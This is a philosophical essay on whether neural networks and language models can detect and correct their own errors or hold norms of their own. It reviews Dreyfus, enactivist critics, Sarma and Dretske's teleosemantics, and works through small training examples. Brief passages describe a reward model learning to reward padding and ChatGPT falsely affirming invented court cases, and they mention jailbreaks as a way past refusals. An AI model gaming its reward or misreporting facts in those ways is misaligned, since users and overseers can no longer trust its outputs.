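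He described a device that learns the shortest way across a city. For each intersection, it stores a preferred direction and an estimate of the distance still to go. Suppose the estimate at one intersection is 10 blocks. The device goes 3 blocks to the next intersection, where the estimate is 5. The total is 8, so the learning algorithm lowers the first estimate toward 8, perhaps to 9, and makes that turn more likely in future. If the city later closes a street, the measured distances change and the estimates gradually adjust.

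No person has to notice the error, because the device compares its estimate for one intersection with the sum of a measured distance and its estimate for a later one. But the algorithm always adjusts the estimate for the earlier intersection, even if the later estimate is wrong, whereas the walker at the river had to work out which of two beliefs to give up.

Someone also has to write the rule that sets the reward or penalty for each step. For routes and games, Dreyfus said, the rule follows from the problem, but in most of human life it doesn't. Even if we assume, simplistically, that people only try to maximise their satisfaction, a programmer would need a rule for how much satisfaction every possible action brings in every possible situation. People have no such rule and don't need one, because their needs, desires and emotions give them a direct sense of whether they are behaving appropriately.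 A dinner guest who has talked for too long may feel awkward before she has formed any opinion about how long guests should talk.

Dreyfus suspected that this sense depends on having a living body and growing up in a culture, an idea that later critics developed. His argument about reward doesn't depend on that suspicion. The programmer, not the device, decides whether short routes are good. If the programmer had accidentally typed a minus sign, the device would have learned to take the longest routes it could find, and nothing in it would have registered that as a mistake.

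### Experts don't deliberate either

Dreyfus held that skilled people mostly don't think before they change, so his complaint about networks is not that they change without thinking. In the account of skill he took from his brother, a beginner at chess applies rules about the value of pieces and control of the centre. With experience she starts to see features that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player chooses a goal and looks for whatever bears on it, and a proficient one sees at a glance where the game is heading. An expert looks at the board and the right move comes to her. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that she still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously, just as we don't suppose that people who learned to cycle with training wheels now use invisible ones.

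Further practice then improves an expert by changing her brain. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that these changes are "not describable at a higher level of abstraction", although her early lessons influence them. They also use such lessons to explain why experts who have met different cases tend to agree. If they are right, a grandmaster can play better this year than last without having revised any belief about chess, because her synapses have changed, much as a network's weights change in training.

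So Dreyfus could not object to training merely because it works by adjusting connections. The difference he saw is that experts can do more than perform smoothly. According to the brothers, professionals with time to think ask whether their past experience is relevant to the case in front of them, and whether they have overlooked another way of looking at it. They seldom deliberate about rules. For example, a car dealer with thirty years' experience might have asked himself these questions during the oil crisis in the winter of 1973. Dreyfus was mostly denying that networks meet the second of the four conditions for self-revision, detection, by any standard of their own.

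### Targets that nobody writes

Self-supervised training challenges Dreyfus's claim about good examples. Rothschild argues that supervised learning is still at the core of language models, image generators and game-playing programs, but that an automatic procedure now supplies the targets. For a language model, nobody goes through the text deciding which continuations are good.

Dreyfus could say that the intelligence now comes from the millions of people who wrote the text. That is partly true, but they weren't choosing examples to teach a network, and much of what they wrote is wrong or contradicts other text in the data. The trainers still choose the text and set the task of predicting it.

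This kind of training can also adapt a model to a change in the world without anyone noticing the change. Suppose a model has learned from newspapers printed before the oil crisis, and training continues on newspapers from the following winter. For the price of a barrel in dollars, the model gives "three" a probability of 0.9 and "twelve" a probability of 0.01. When the next word is "twelve", the loss is about 4.6, compared with 0.1 for "three", and the update makes "twelve" more likely. Dreyfus's premise that a human must spot the failure and supply the correct answer therefore doesn't hold for this kind of training.

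However, the procedure would have made the same update if the newspaper had misprinted the price. It detects a mismatch with the text, and people decided that the model should match the text. It also works only while training continues. Once the company has released the model, people again have to decide that it is out of date.

Self-play removes even the human examples. Dreyfus already knew of a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without any expert telling it which moves or positions were good. The result of a game doesn't show which moves won it, so the procedure trains the network to predict the outcome from each position. The target for each prediction is either the final result or, as in the city example, the network's own prediction from a later position. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,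 later extended the approach to chess and Go.

People who lose to such a program can't have supplied the judgement behind its moves. Self-play therefore refutes the idea that a network's competence must be copied from its trainer, at least for games. But it doesn't affect the argument about reward, since the rules of backgammon determine who has won. The brothers had said there was no obvious theoretical reason why networks should fail at chess, where human needs and desires hardly matter.

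Rothschild thinks the breakthroughs in language and games came when researchers found ways to turn each problem into one with usable training targets, which he calls a conceptual advance as well as an engineering one. Dreyfus's claim that people supply the intelligence is more plausible about this step than about the choice of individual examples.

### Rewards learned from people

Reward models answer part of Dreyfus's other argument. Nobody can write down how good every possible reply to every possible question would be, but people can usually say which of two replies they prefer. Trainers collect many such choices and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which scores each reply. In the usual method, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first reply. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and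 if the first is higher by 1, it is about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model's scores then serve as the reward for training the original network.

So the programmer doesn't have to state the rule, though Dreyfus had assumed this was necessary. Dreyfus himself wrote that experts usually can't explain their skill but can judge quickly and easily how desirable a situation is. A reward model uses that ability without requiring an explanation.

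Yet the reward model is trained by supervised learning on examples that people judged, which is the arrangement Dreyfus criticised. It also has the tank problem. If people preferred replies that were both more accurate and longer, their choices would fit a preference for accuracy and a preference for length equally well. A reward model that learned to prefer length would reward padding, and the network it trains would learn to pad. Nothing in either network would identify this as an error. A person would have to read the replies, judge the padding to be a mistake and collect new comparisons.

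### Flagging the unfamiliar

Engineers have also built methods to detect when a network's training no longer fits, which Dreyfus says a network can't do. The simplest is to flag any input for which the network's highest probability is low. This catches some hard cases, but a network whose only outputs are "tank" and "no tank" must divide all its probability between them, even if the photograph shows a kitchen. It may give one of them 0.98, and then the photograph isn't flagged.

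Another method uses the kind of disagreement between networks that worried Dreyfus and Dreyfus. Engineers train several copies of a network from different starting weights and flag the inputs on which the copies disagree. The two small tank networks agree on every training example, but for a tank under cloud one outputs 1 and the other 0. A program that compares their outputs could pass that photograph to a person or decline to answer. Dreyfus's unqualified claim that networks cannot recognise a bad fit is therefore out of date, provided that we count the copies and the comparison as one system.

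The method fails if the copies share a mistake. If both had started with weights that led them to rely on the sun alone, they would have agreed that there was no tank. It also fails in the car dealer's case, because the network receives only the season and the average income. Those inputs are familiar in the winter of 1973, but the number of large cars people buy has changed.

A program could also detect this by comparing each month's forecast with actual sales and training the network again when the gap becomes too large. But someone would first have to decide how large is too large. A dealer who can't afford unsold stock might set the limit at five cars, while one with plenty of space might set it at fifty. The network's forecasts would be the same for both dealers, but a gap of ten cars would count as a mistake only under the first dealer's limit.

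## Later critics: no self-maintenance, no commitments, no norms of its own

A car dealer who can't afford unsold stock has his own reason to call a forecast that is off by ten cars a mistake, because enough such errors would ruin him. The program that makes his forecasts loses nothing when they are wrong. Some critics conclude from this that a network has no standards of its own, because they believe standards come from the needs of living things. Others think standards come from commitment, such as a scientist's commitment to getting a result right.

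### Why sugar is good for a bacterium

A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. Sugar keeps it alive and poison breaks it down, so one is good for it and the other bad for it, whether or not anybody is watching. But twenty degrees is the right setting for a thermostat only because someone in the house chose it, and setting it to five would not damage the thermostat.

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for what sets the bacterium apart. An autopoietic system makes and maintains its own parts. In the preprint *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology, explains how a cell does this. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which they do only in a regulated chemical environment.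 The cell's membrane maintains that environment by letting nutrients in and waste out, and the membrane itself is made of proteins and fats that the metabolism produced. Biologists call this mutual dependence between processes organisational closure.

A cell also has to keep working at this, because it falls apart if it runs out of energy. Defenders of this approach call the condition precariousness and derive norms from it. If a system can fail to persist, some things help it persist and others hinder it, so things can be better or worse for that system. This isn't true of a system that will go on existing whatever it does. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger said that if you don't have to contribute to your own existence, "nothing is good or bad for you".

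### Algorithmic mimicry

According to Jaeger, a program's goals always come from outside. People supply its instructions, its data, its objective and the computer it runs on, so it always acts on someone's behalf. He thinks self-supervised training only makes this harder to see, since people still set the task of completing text. He proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" because a program may do very well at such a task without having any goal of its own.

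He gives two further differences between programs and organisms. First, engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines. They can store a program, erase it from one machine and load it onto another a year later, and it will work as before. A cell's genes can't be separated from its machinery like this, because they code for the enzymes that read and copy them. Second, a program's world contains only the variables and rules its designers gave it, so every problem it meets is already well defined, whereas an organism first has to work out which problems matter.

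The last claim is hard to reconcile with what language models do. A user can describe a vague worry about her business, and a model will suggest several ways of stating the problem. Jaeger could reply that all of them are recombinations of text that people wrote, and that none of them matters to the model. His objection would then rest on the argument about goals and survival rather than on what the program can do.

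Jaeger also concedes that programs can imitate self-production. John von Neumann designed patterns on a grid that copy themselves, and in some later systems a program's operations can redefine its own rules. In Turing's terms, such a program changes rules that ordinary training leaves fixed. But Jaeger argues that the simulation would be incomplete and that the program would still depend on hardware somebody else provided. To escape that dependence, it would have to build its own hardware for its own purposes, which would require new materials and a new kind of computer. In the Brain Inspired interview, he agreed that people might one day build a device that could judge what is good or bad for it, though he thought this was a long way off. So his objection is to computers as we now design them, not to artificial systems in general.

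### Three conditions on agency

Barandiaran and Almendros apply similar ideas to language models in more detail in *Transforming Agency* (2024), also a preprint. They belong to the enactive tradition, which holds that minds arise from the activity of living bodies. They define an agent as a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms of its own, and derive three conditions from this definition.

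The condition they call individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and so to mark itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium builds its own membrane, whereas a language model depends on people to build it and keep it running. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the weights or the chips, and the chips would run any other program just as well. A model's own activity doesn't affect it, since its weights are the same after a conversation as before.

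Normativity requires a system's norms to come from what it needs to survive. A language model is not at risk, and its loss function comes from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros thought this was visible in how models behave. They said that the models of 2023 and 2024 could find errors in their own answers when asked, but never did so without being asked. Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and these models often stop to correct a step without a prompt. The behavioural evidence is therefore out of date, but the claim about where the norms come from still applies, because people chose the rewards that made the models check their work.

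Their last condition is interactional asymmetry: the system must be the source of what happens between it and its surroundings. When a nurse tends to a hospital patient's needs, the patient isn't the one acting. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model mostly reacts to prompts. They allow that it partly meets the condition when engineers add memory, tools and planning, because its earlier outputs then direct what it does next. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* agrees that models are not yet agents but suggests that combining such additions might produce one. Barandiaran and Almendros think the model would still have no identity or norms of its own.

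The nurse example also applies to training. Even if an update removed a model's error and somehow benefited the model, the model would be in the same position as the man in the hospital bed. This is the authorship condition again, and it doesn't depend on biology, since the walker was alive when the hypnotist removed her belief in the bridge and she still didn't revise that belief.

The three conditions will not persuade everyone. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models easily count as agents if having a mind means representing the world and drawing inferences, as many philosophers and cognitive scientists believe. To reject that view, they rely on the broader case for the enactive approach, which most defenders of networks would dispute.

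### Needs and beliefs

Suppose a chemist adds a substance to the water that triggers the bacterium's sugar receptors but has no food value. The bacterium swims towards it and wastes energy. By the standard of its own survival this is a mistake, but nothing in the bacterium registers it as one. Self-maintenance may give a system a standard it can fail to meet, but it doesn't enable the system to detect the failure or assess what to do about it.

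The standard is also the wrong one for beliefs. A sick man who overestimates his chances of recovery may live longer because of it, but his belief is still false. The walker was wrong about the footbridge because there was no footbridge, and she would have been just as wrong if she had no need to cross the river.

Barandiaran and Almendros have a partial answer, because they don't think all norms come from metabolism. They think a person is also a network of habits that sustain one another and give her an identity with its own norms. Their example is their own struggle to write their paper well, which has to do with being philosophers and very little to do with staying alive. They add that someone who prefers to talk about representations could call this a network of beliefs that grows and maintains itself.

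That brings self-maintenance closer to revising a belief, since a new belief that conflicts with the rest of the network disturbs it. But a network can also preserve itself by rejecting the evidence. A man who has built his friendships and career around a conspiracy theory protects his identity by explaining away every document that refutes it. If he changes his mind, he gives up part of what he had been maintaining. So helping a network of beliefs survive can't be what makes a change a correction. And if a network of habits is enough for norms, it is less obvious that a system must be alive to have them.

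An artificial system could also be precarious. Suppose two warehouse robots run the same program, but one draws mains power through the floor, while the other runs on a battery and loses its memory if the battery goes flat. Each drives to the north corner, where its map shows a charging point, compares its camera image of the empty corner with the map, and deletes the charging point. Only the second robot is precarious, but both went through the same steps. If the first robot didn't revise its map, it is hard to see how the battery could mean that the second one did.

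Jaeger would not accept the second robot as an agent in any case, because it doesn't make its own parts and engineers decided that it should look for chargers. Barandiaran and Almendros require only that a system produce or sustain itself, a standard the robot comes closer to meeting. They could still object that an engineer chose what would count as its death, but a bacterium didn't choose the conditions of its survival either, since evolution set them. The remaining difference is that the bacterium constantly rebuilds the body that has those needs, while the robot only recharges.

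Needs may also matter because a system that cares about nothing seems to have no reason to prefer one correction to another, or to make any. The walker checked her position because she wanted to cross the river, and if she had wanted nothing she might never have looked at the map. This is a good argument that evaluation depends on wanting something. To use it against networks, though, the critics would also have to show that only self-producing systems can want things, and the example of the bacterium doesn't show that.

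### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In his book *Having Thought* (1998), he connected caring with standards more than with survival. Suppose a physics student times a falling ball and calculates that gravity accelerates it at 12 metres per second squared, when the textbook says 9.8. She can't just accept the result, so she checks the stopwatch and drops the ball again. If she kept getting 12 and could find nothing wrong with the experiment, she would eventually have to question what she had been taught. Haugeland thought that people's beliefs are about the world partly because people refuse to accept results that their understanding rules out, and are prepared to give up that understanding if everything else fails.

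Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished reckoning, the calculation that computers do extremely well, from judgement, which requires a commitment to the world itself and concern for whether one's representations are true of it.

This is a better reason than metabolism for thinking that revision requires something to be at stake. The student's life is not in danger, and a professor with a secure job would have just as much reason to check. Her commitment also contributes to the revision, since it makes her go back to the stopwatch. The update rule in gradient descent, given a target of 12, simply moves the network's output towards 12. But a trained network that reads the student's notebook might well point out that 12 can't be right, and Haugeland would then have to say what else it must do to count as caring. One possible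 answer is that it must keep objecting when pressed to agree.

In a June 2026 preprint, Keshet argued that language models do not own what they say. The argument is mainly about moral responsibility, which Keshet thinks requires an agent that can commit itself and regard its actions as its own. When a language model writes, a program usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model has calculated. Suppose someone asks whether to keep an inconvenient promise, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. If the program picks "no", the random draw made the difference. Keshet concludes that such variation is not choice. Keshet also holds, like Searle, that the outputs have only derived intentionality, and concludes that they are not the model's own commitments.

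Keshet is right about the random draw, but the draw comes after the network has calculated the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If anything in the model resembles weighing the options, it happens during that calculation. Similarly, a man who can't decide between two jobs and tosses a coin hasn't chosen by tossing it, but he may have thought hard about the jobs beforehand. Engineers can also make the program always pick the most probable token, which removes the randomness without changing the calculation. The argument about sampling therefore doesn't show whether the model weighs anything.

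To rule that out, Keshet relies on the premise that a model only turns inputs into probabilities for outputs, using statistical patterns it has learned. It doesn't follow that the model can't respond to reasons. A complete enough description of the walker's brain would also give the probability of everything she might do next, given what she sees. Keshet accepts that people can act freely even if their actions have causes, provided they respond to reasons, so the existence of such a description doesn't rule out free action. Keshet needs evidence that the patterns inside a model fail to track reasons, but the argument assumes this instead of deriving it from the mechanism.

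Keshet's example of inconsistency is more convincing. A model may output the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another. A commitment is supposed to bind the person who makes it. If a woman promises a friend on Monday to return a book by the end of the week, she still owes it on Friday. Unless someone gives the model a record of Monday's conversation, nothing it produced then constrains it on Friday. But this results from how companies run their models and has nothing to do with probabilities. A stored record of its past statements would at least let the model detect the conflict. The two sides disagree about whether it would then feel bound by those statements or only produce text that fits them.

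### Norms that can't be traded

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, another preprint, claims to prove that no system built on optimisation can be governed by norms. For Sarma, a rule might forbid a particular output, while a norm, such as not asserting what your evidence doesn't support, also applies to cases that nobody listed in advance. To be governed by a norm, a system must treat some boundaries as fixed, whatever it would gain by crossing them, and must stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma argues that the decision to stop can't come from further reasoning, because a system can't rely on faulty reasoning to detect its own faults, and a second process to check the first would need a third to check it. Something has to interrupt the system directly, as pain makes a person pull her hand off a hot stove.

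Sarma argues that training with a reward model combines everything people value in a reply into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it as soon as pleasing the user is worth 101. If an output is forbidden, the system moves on to the one with the next-highest score instead of stopping. In Sarma's view, training a model to refuse requests or follow written principles only adjusts the score, and a filter that blocks bad outputs is somebody else's control over the system.

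One of Sarma's examples is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case in which lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that they were. A careful colleague without evidence would have stopped, and Sarma thinks a system of this kind can't. The episode shows that the model didn't stop, but it doesn't show that no model trained this way could.

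The proof covers systems in which maximising an objective determines every step. That describes training reasonably well, but a finished model normally runs on its trained weights without calculating any reward. Sarma accepts a similar distinction for humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but it did so by producing mechanisms that follow "their own internal logic", including the ability to stop and think. Sarma doesn't extend this to networks, on the grounds that any disposition produced by gradient descent is by definition a weighted part of the reward function. But that definition would also make a person's ability to stop and think a part of her reproductive success.

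A small example shows that training on a single number can produce a boundary that isn't for sale. A network receives the benefit of a possible action, and a harm signal that is 1 if the action would hurt someone and 0 if not. Its output, which says how strongly to act, is:

benefit × (1 − weight × harm signal)

The weight starts at 0, so the harm signal has no effect on the output. The trainer supplies one example, with a benefit of 2, a harm signal of 1 and a target of 0. The output is 2, and the loss, half the squared error, is also 2. Raising the weight by a small amount lowers the output by twice that amount, so the gradient is 2 × (−2) = −4. With a learning rate of 0.25, one step of gradient descent takes the weight from 0 to 1. The output is now zero whenever the harm signal is 1, whatever the benefit.

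The designer made this easy by having the network multiply the benefit by the other term, and the example is not evidence that language models contain anything similar. Sarma takes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, as a sign that the model's refusals can always be outweighed. Some jailbreaks may work that way. Others may disguise the request, which in the small network would mean a harm signal of 0 for a harmful action. Researchers would have to look at what the model computed to find out which happened.

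The small network also raises a doubt about the conditions. It stops when it receives the harm signal, without comparing rewards, so no benefit can outweigh that boundary. On Sarma's account this brings it close to being an agent, yet the boundary works like a lock on a door and involves no commitment to avoiding harm.

Revising a belief doesn't mostly depend on non-negotiable boundaries, either. The walker weighed the age of her map against the bearing on the church tower. If she had treated the map as beyond question, she would have kept looking for the bridge. She might treat a norm about evidence as beyond question, such as not believing something merely because it would be convenient, but most people sometimes break that norm and still revise their beliefs.

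## The reply from learned representations

Searle, and later Keshet, held that a computer's states mean something only because people interpret them. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, thought that learning can give an internal state a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. His account doesn't require a metabolism or a commitment to the truth, so a trained network might satisfy it.

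Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of philosophy course notes, describes Dretske as accepting the Chinese room argument and treating it as an engineering problem about what a machine needs for meaning besides following a program. His one restriction was that a recipe for thought can't include other people's interpretations of the machine, just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient.

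### From indicating to representing

Dretske started with signs that carry information whether or not anyone reads them, such as tracks in the snow. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. A reading on his fuel gauge carries the information that he has some fuel left only if the gauge never gives that reading when the tank is empty. By this strict standard, there is no false information. Beliefs can be false, so a belief must be more than a state that carries information.

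Dretske's full theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), adds learning. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains the theory with the example of a rat in a cage. When a light comes on, some state of the rat's brain changes, and Dretske would say that this state indicates the light. At first the state has no effect on whether the rat presses a lever in the cage. Then the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing. Gradually, the state that indicates the light comes to cause presses, while states that indicate other things do not.

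Dretske claims that this state, rather than another, gained control of the paw because it indicates the light, and whether pressing brought food depended on the light. From then on the state has the function of indicating the light, which for Dretske means that it represents the light. It can now also be wrong, for instance if a blow to the head triggers it in the dark. He regarded such a state as a simple belief.

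This left Dretske to say what the meaning of a brain state explains, since nerves and muscles seem to account for every movement of the paw. His answer distinguishes two kinds of cause, which Lockery and Stich illustrate with a garage door. On a warm afternoon, a friend's garage door opens by itself. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The heat is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat is connected to the garage door rather than the doorbell. Perhaps the friend wired it that way to let the dog out in warm weather. If so, his wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why the system is built so that heat opens the door.

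The light is the triggering cause of the rat's press, and a neuroscientist could trace every step from the eye to the paw. The structuring cause is in the rat's past, when the brain state indicated the light and pressing in the light brought food. Dretske thought that when we explain an animal's behaviour by what it believes, we are giving the behaviour's structuring cause, so we aren't competing with the neuroscientist.

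The thermostat's strip also has the function of indicating something, and it is in the circuit for that reason. But a person put it there knowing what it indicates, so the explanation depends on that person's beliefs. Nobody chose a state in the rat's brain and connected it to the paw. Dretske therefore thought the learned state means something to the rat itself, whereas the strip's meaning is borrowed from the people who designed and installed it.

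Dretske had taken a stricter view a few years earlier, in *Machines and the Mental* (1985). In lines quoted by the philosopher Ansgar Beckermann, he grouped a dog that can sniff out marijuana with machines. He wrote that both respond to meaningful signs, but "it isn't the meaning of the signs that figures in the explanation" of what they do.

### The same steps in a network

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reduces the theory to three conditions and applies them to machine learning. The conditions are that a state inside the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings, that the system learns to produce a certain output in that state, and that it learns this partly because of the correlation. Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets.

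A network with two weights can meet these conditions. Suppose one of its signals is +1 for a red pellet and −1 for a green one, and the other is +1 for a round pellet and −1 for a square one. The output is the weighted sum of the two signals, and both weights start at 0. The training set has one pellet of each of the four kinds, with a target of +1 ("eat") for the red ones and −1 for the green ones.

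Averaged over the four pellets, the gradient of the usual squared-error loss is −1 for the colour weight. It is 0 for the shape weight, because roundness matches the right answer as often as not. With a learning rate of 1, a single step gives weights of 1 and 0, and the network no longer makes errors. If the trainer had labelled the round pellets as food, the same step would have given 0 and 1. In this example, each weight rises by exactly the correlation between its signal and the target. The colour signal gained control of the output because of what it indicates, as Dretske required.

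Real nervous systems sometimes work in a similar way. Lockery and Stich describe experiments on a sea slug in which researchers stimulated a touch-sensitive neuron and shocked the animal's tail at the same time. This strengthened the link from that neuron to the one that withdraws the gill, but not the link from a second touch-sensitive neuron whose activity they had not paired with a shock.

Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, satisfies Dretske's conditions too. Some pattern of activity in it correlates with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern leads to the label "panda". But Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, on the grounds that nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in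 networks.

The theory also offers an answer to Searle's question about which interpretation of the symbols is correct. For the family-tree network, the answer depends on where the training facts came from. If they were facts about a family, the hidden units represent generations, but the same units with the same weights would represent something else if the facts were about a firm. Origin also determines whether a banknote is money, which is why even a perfect forgery doesn't count.

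Some people find this reliance on history hard to accept. An engineer could type the weights 1 and 0 into the pellet network by hand, and it would behave exactly like the trained one, but by Dretske's standard its colour signal would represent nothing to it. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, asks us to imagine a person who came into existence five minutes ago and has no history of learning. We would still explain what he does by his reasons. Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of a person that formed by chance would not immediately be an agent. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) proposes, as a middle position, that designers could load a machine with states that are bound to become representations later. An ordinary copy of a trained network is less of a problem, since its weights still come from the original's training.

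### Representations in language models

Dretske's theory is one version of teleosemantics, the view that what a state represents depends on the function evolution or learning gave it. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this view to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that a model's states can refer to things in the world if they carry information about those things and were selected for doing so. They think a model needs no camera or body for this, and that models trained on human feedback are especially good candidates. Text prediction rewards a model for matching text, whereas human raters also reward it for giving true answers.

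In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that language models meet the main conditions of several theories of representation, including teleosemantic ones. They are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), Grindrod argues instead that even if a model has no thoughts, its words can have meaning because they belong to a language that already exists. That may well be right, but it doesn't help much with self-revision, because something can contain meaningful words without having beliefs, as a railway timetable does.

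To show that a model has representations of its own, researchers need to find a state inside it that carries information and show that the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such a test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with "Austin". The prompt did not mention Texas, but they found a pattern inside the model associated with Texas. That pattern could have been a by-product with no effect on the answer, so they suppressed it and activated the one for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento". When they used the pattern for the Byzantine Empire, the answer was "Constantinople".

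This is good evidence that the pattern controls the output as its apparent content would suggest. It doesn't show how the connection arose, and Dretske's theory depends on that. Still, the model's weights began as random numbers, so it is hard to see what other than training could have connected the Texas pattern to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also reported that the method gave them a satisfying account of what the model was doing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

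### What exactly does the state represent?

A state that indicates one thing usually indicates several others, and Lockery and Stich doubt that an appeal to function can determine which of them the state represents. Their example, taken from Dretske, is a bird that has eaten monarch butterflies. Most monarchs taste foul, so the bird learns to avoid them. It then also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. The state that makes the bird turn away could represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or anything that looks like a monarch.

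By Dretske's reasoning, it should represent the foul-tasting ones, because only they gave the bird a reason to avoid anything. But if the experimenter rewards the rat for only some of its presses in the light, the same reasoning implies that the rat's brain state represents only the flashes during which pressing brings food, although the rat can't tell them from the others. If the state instead represents everything that sets it off, it can never be wrong, which Dretske couldn't accept. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes him as saying that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has, when it gets them right, "something approximating meaning".

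The difficulty affects whether a network has made a mistake at all. One of the two small tank networks ended up relying on the sun alone, so it outputs 1 for a sunny wood with no tank in it. This output is an error if the network's sun signal represents tanks, but if the signal represents sunshine, the output is accurate and there is nothing to correct. One could argue that the signal represents tanks because the trainer would have changed the label if the tank had driven away, but not if a cloud had passed over. The signal's function would then depend on what the trainer was labelling, which brings back Dreyfus's complaint that the trainer decides what counts as a mistake.

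Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's notion is useful in animal psychology but too coarse for human belief. A person can believe that an insect is a monarch, not just that it is either a monarch or a viceroy. A large network might do better than the bird, though. The tank network uses its signal for one purpose, but if a language model uses the same Texas pattern to name the capital, list the neighbouring states and estimate the population, fewer interpretations will fit all of these uses. This reduces the problem without removing it, and the same is probably true of people.

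### Acting for what comes next

Butlin doesn't regard AlexNet as an agent, so he concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. A heart also has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin proposes that an agent is a system that has learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to.

Supervised training can't teach a network this, because the network's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output helps determine the next input, and the reward may come much later. Suppose a game offers a choice between a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the round, and a key, which is worth nothing but opens a door worth 10. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring and corrects it by a fraction of this error:

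error = reward + discount × best estimate for the next situation − current estimate

The discount makes later rewards count for a little less. In this example, the discount is 0.9, each correction is half the error, and all estimates start at 0. The first time the system opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can't exceed 1, so the system now prefers the key, although picking up the key has never itself earned a point. DQN, a system that combined this method with a deep network, learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the screen's pixels and the score.

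On Butlin's account, learning from rewards is not enough for agency. A program that only has to find out which of several slot machines pays best isn't an agent, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. A network that learned by supervised training to copy DQN's moves isn't an agent either, even if it plays exactly as DQN does, because its training was sensitive only to whether its moves matched DQN's. DQN itself remains an agent after its training has stopped, because the consequences of its earlier moves still explain why it makes the moves it does.

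Butlin describes the difference in terms of functions and goals. Training gives functions to parts of AlexNet, much as natural selection gives the heart its function. DQN's training does this too, but it also lets us explain the whole system's outputs by what they tend to achieve over a game. For Butlin, a system has a goal when its outputs can be explained this way.

A language model trained only to predict text has no goals in this sense, because its guesses during training never affect the text it receives next. Butlin says a system that produces language would need training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on complete answers provides both, since each word the model produces becomes part of what it reads next, and the reward depends on the finished answer. So chatbots trained this way probably do have goals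 in this sense. Engineers sometimes treat an entire answer as a single action, which makes the training look more like the slot machine problem, but the early words of an answer still affect the later ones.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and claims that some of these systems, those that use a model of their environment to search ahead, may reasonably be said to act for reasons. His earlier paper describes one such system, R-Max, which keeps a table of where each action is likely to lead and another of how much reward to expect in each situation. Before acting, it works through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps and begins the one with the highest expected total reward.

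In the earlier paper, Butlin treated this search as another way of choosing actions for their outcomes. The case for calling it action for reasons is clearest when the rewards change. Suppose the door stops giving a reward. A system that stores only an overall estimate for the key will keep collecting keys until repeated unrewarded attempts have lowered that estimate. A system that searches ahead will take the coin instead as soon as its table shows that the door is worth nothing. So in this simple case, the system's choice changes when the reason for it no longer holds.

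But the search only compares actions. It doesn't check whether the table is right about the door, and a fixed rule fills in the table from whatever the system observes. R-Max's search is like the walker choosing a new route, but it includes nothing like her checking the map and her position.

### Does learning give a system control?

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agents need control over what they do, and that a system can acquire control only by learning. By control, he means that the mechanism behind an action belongs to the agent. He tests the idea on projective simulation, a simple reinforcement-learning model in which a signal starts a random walk through a network of stored experience, and the walk ends in an action.

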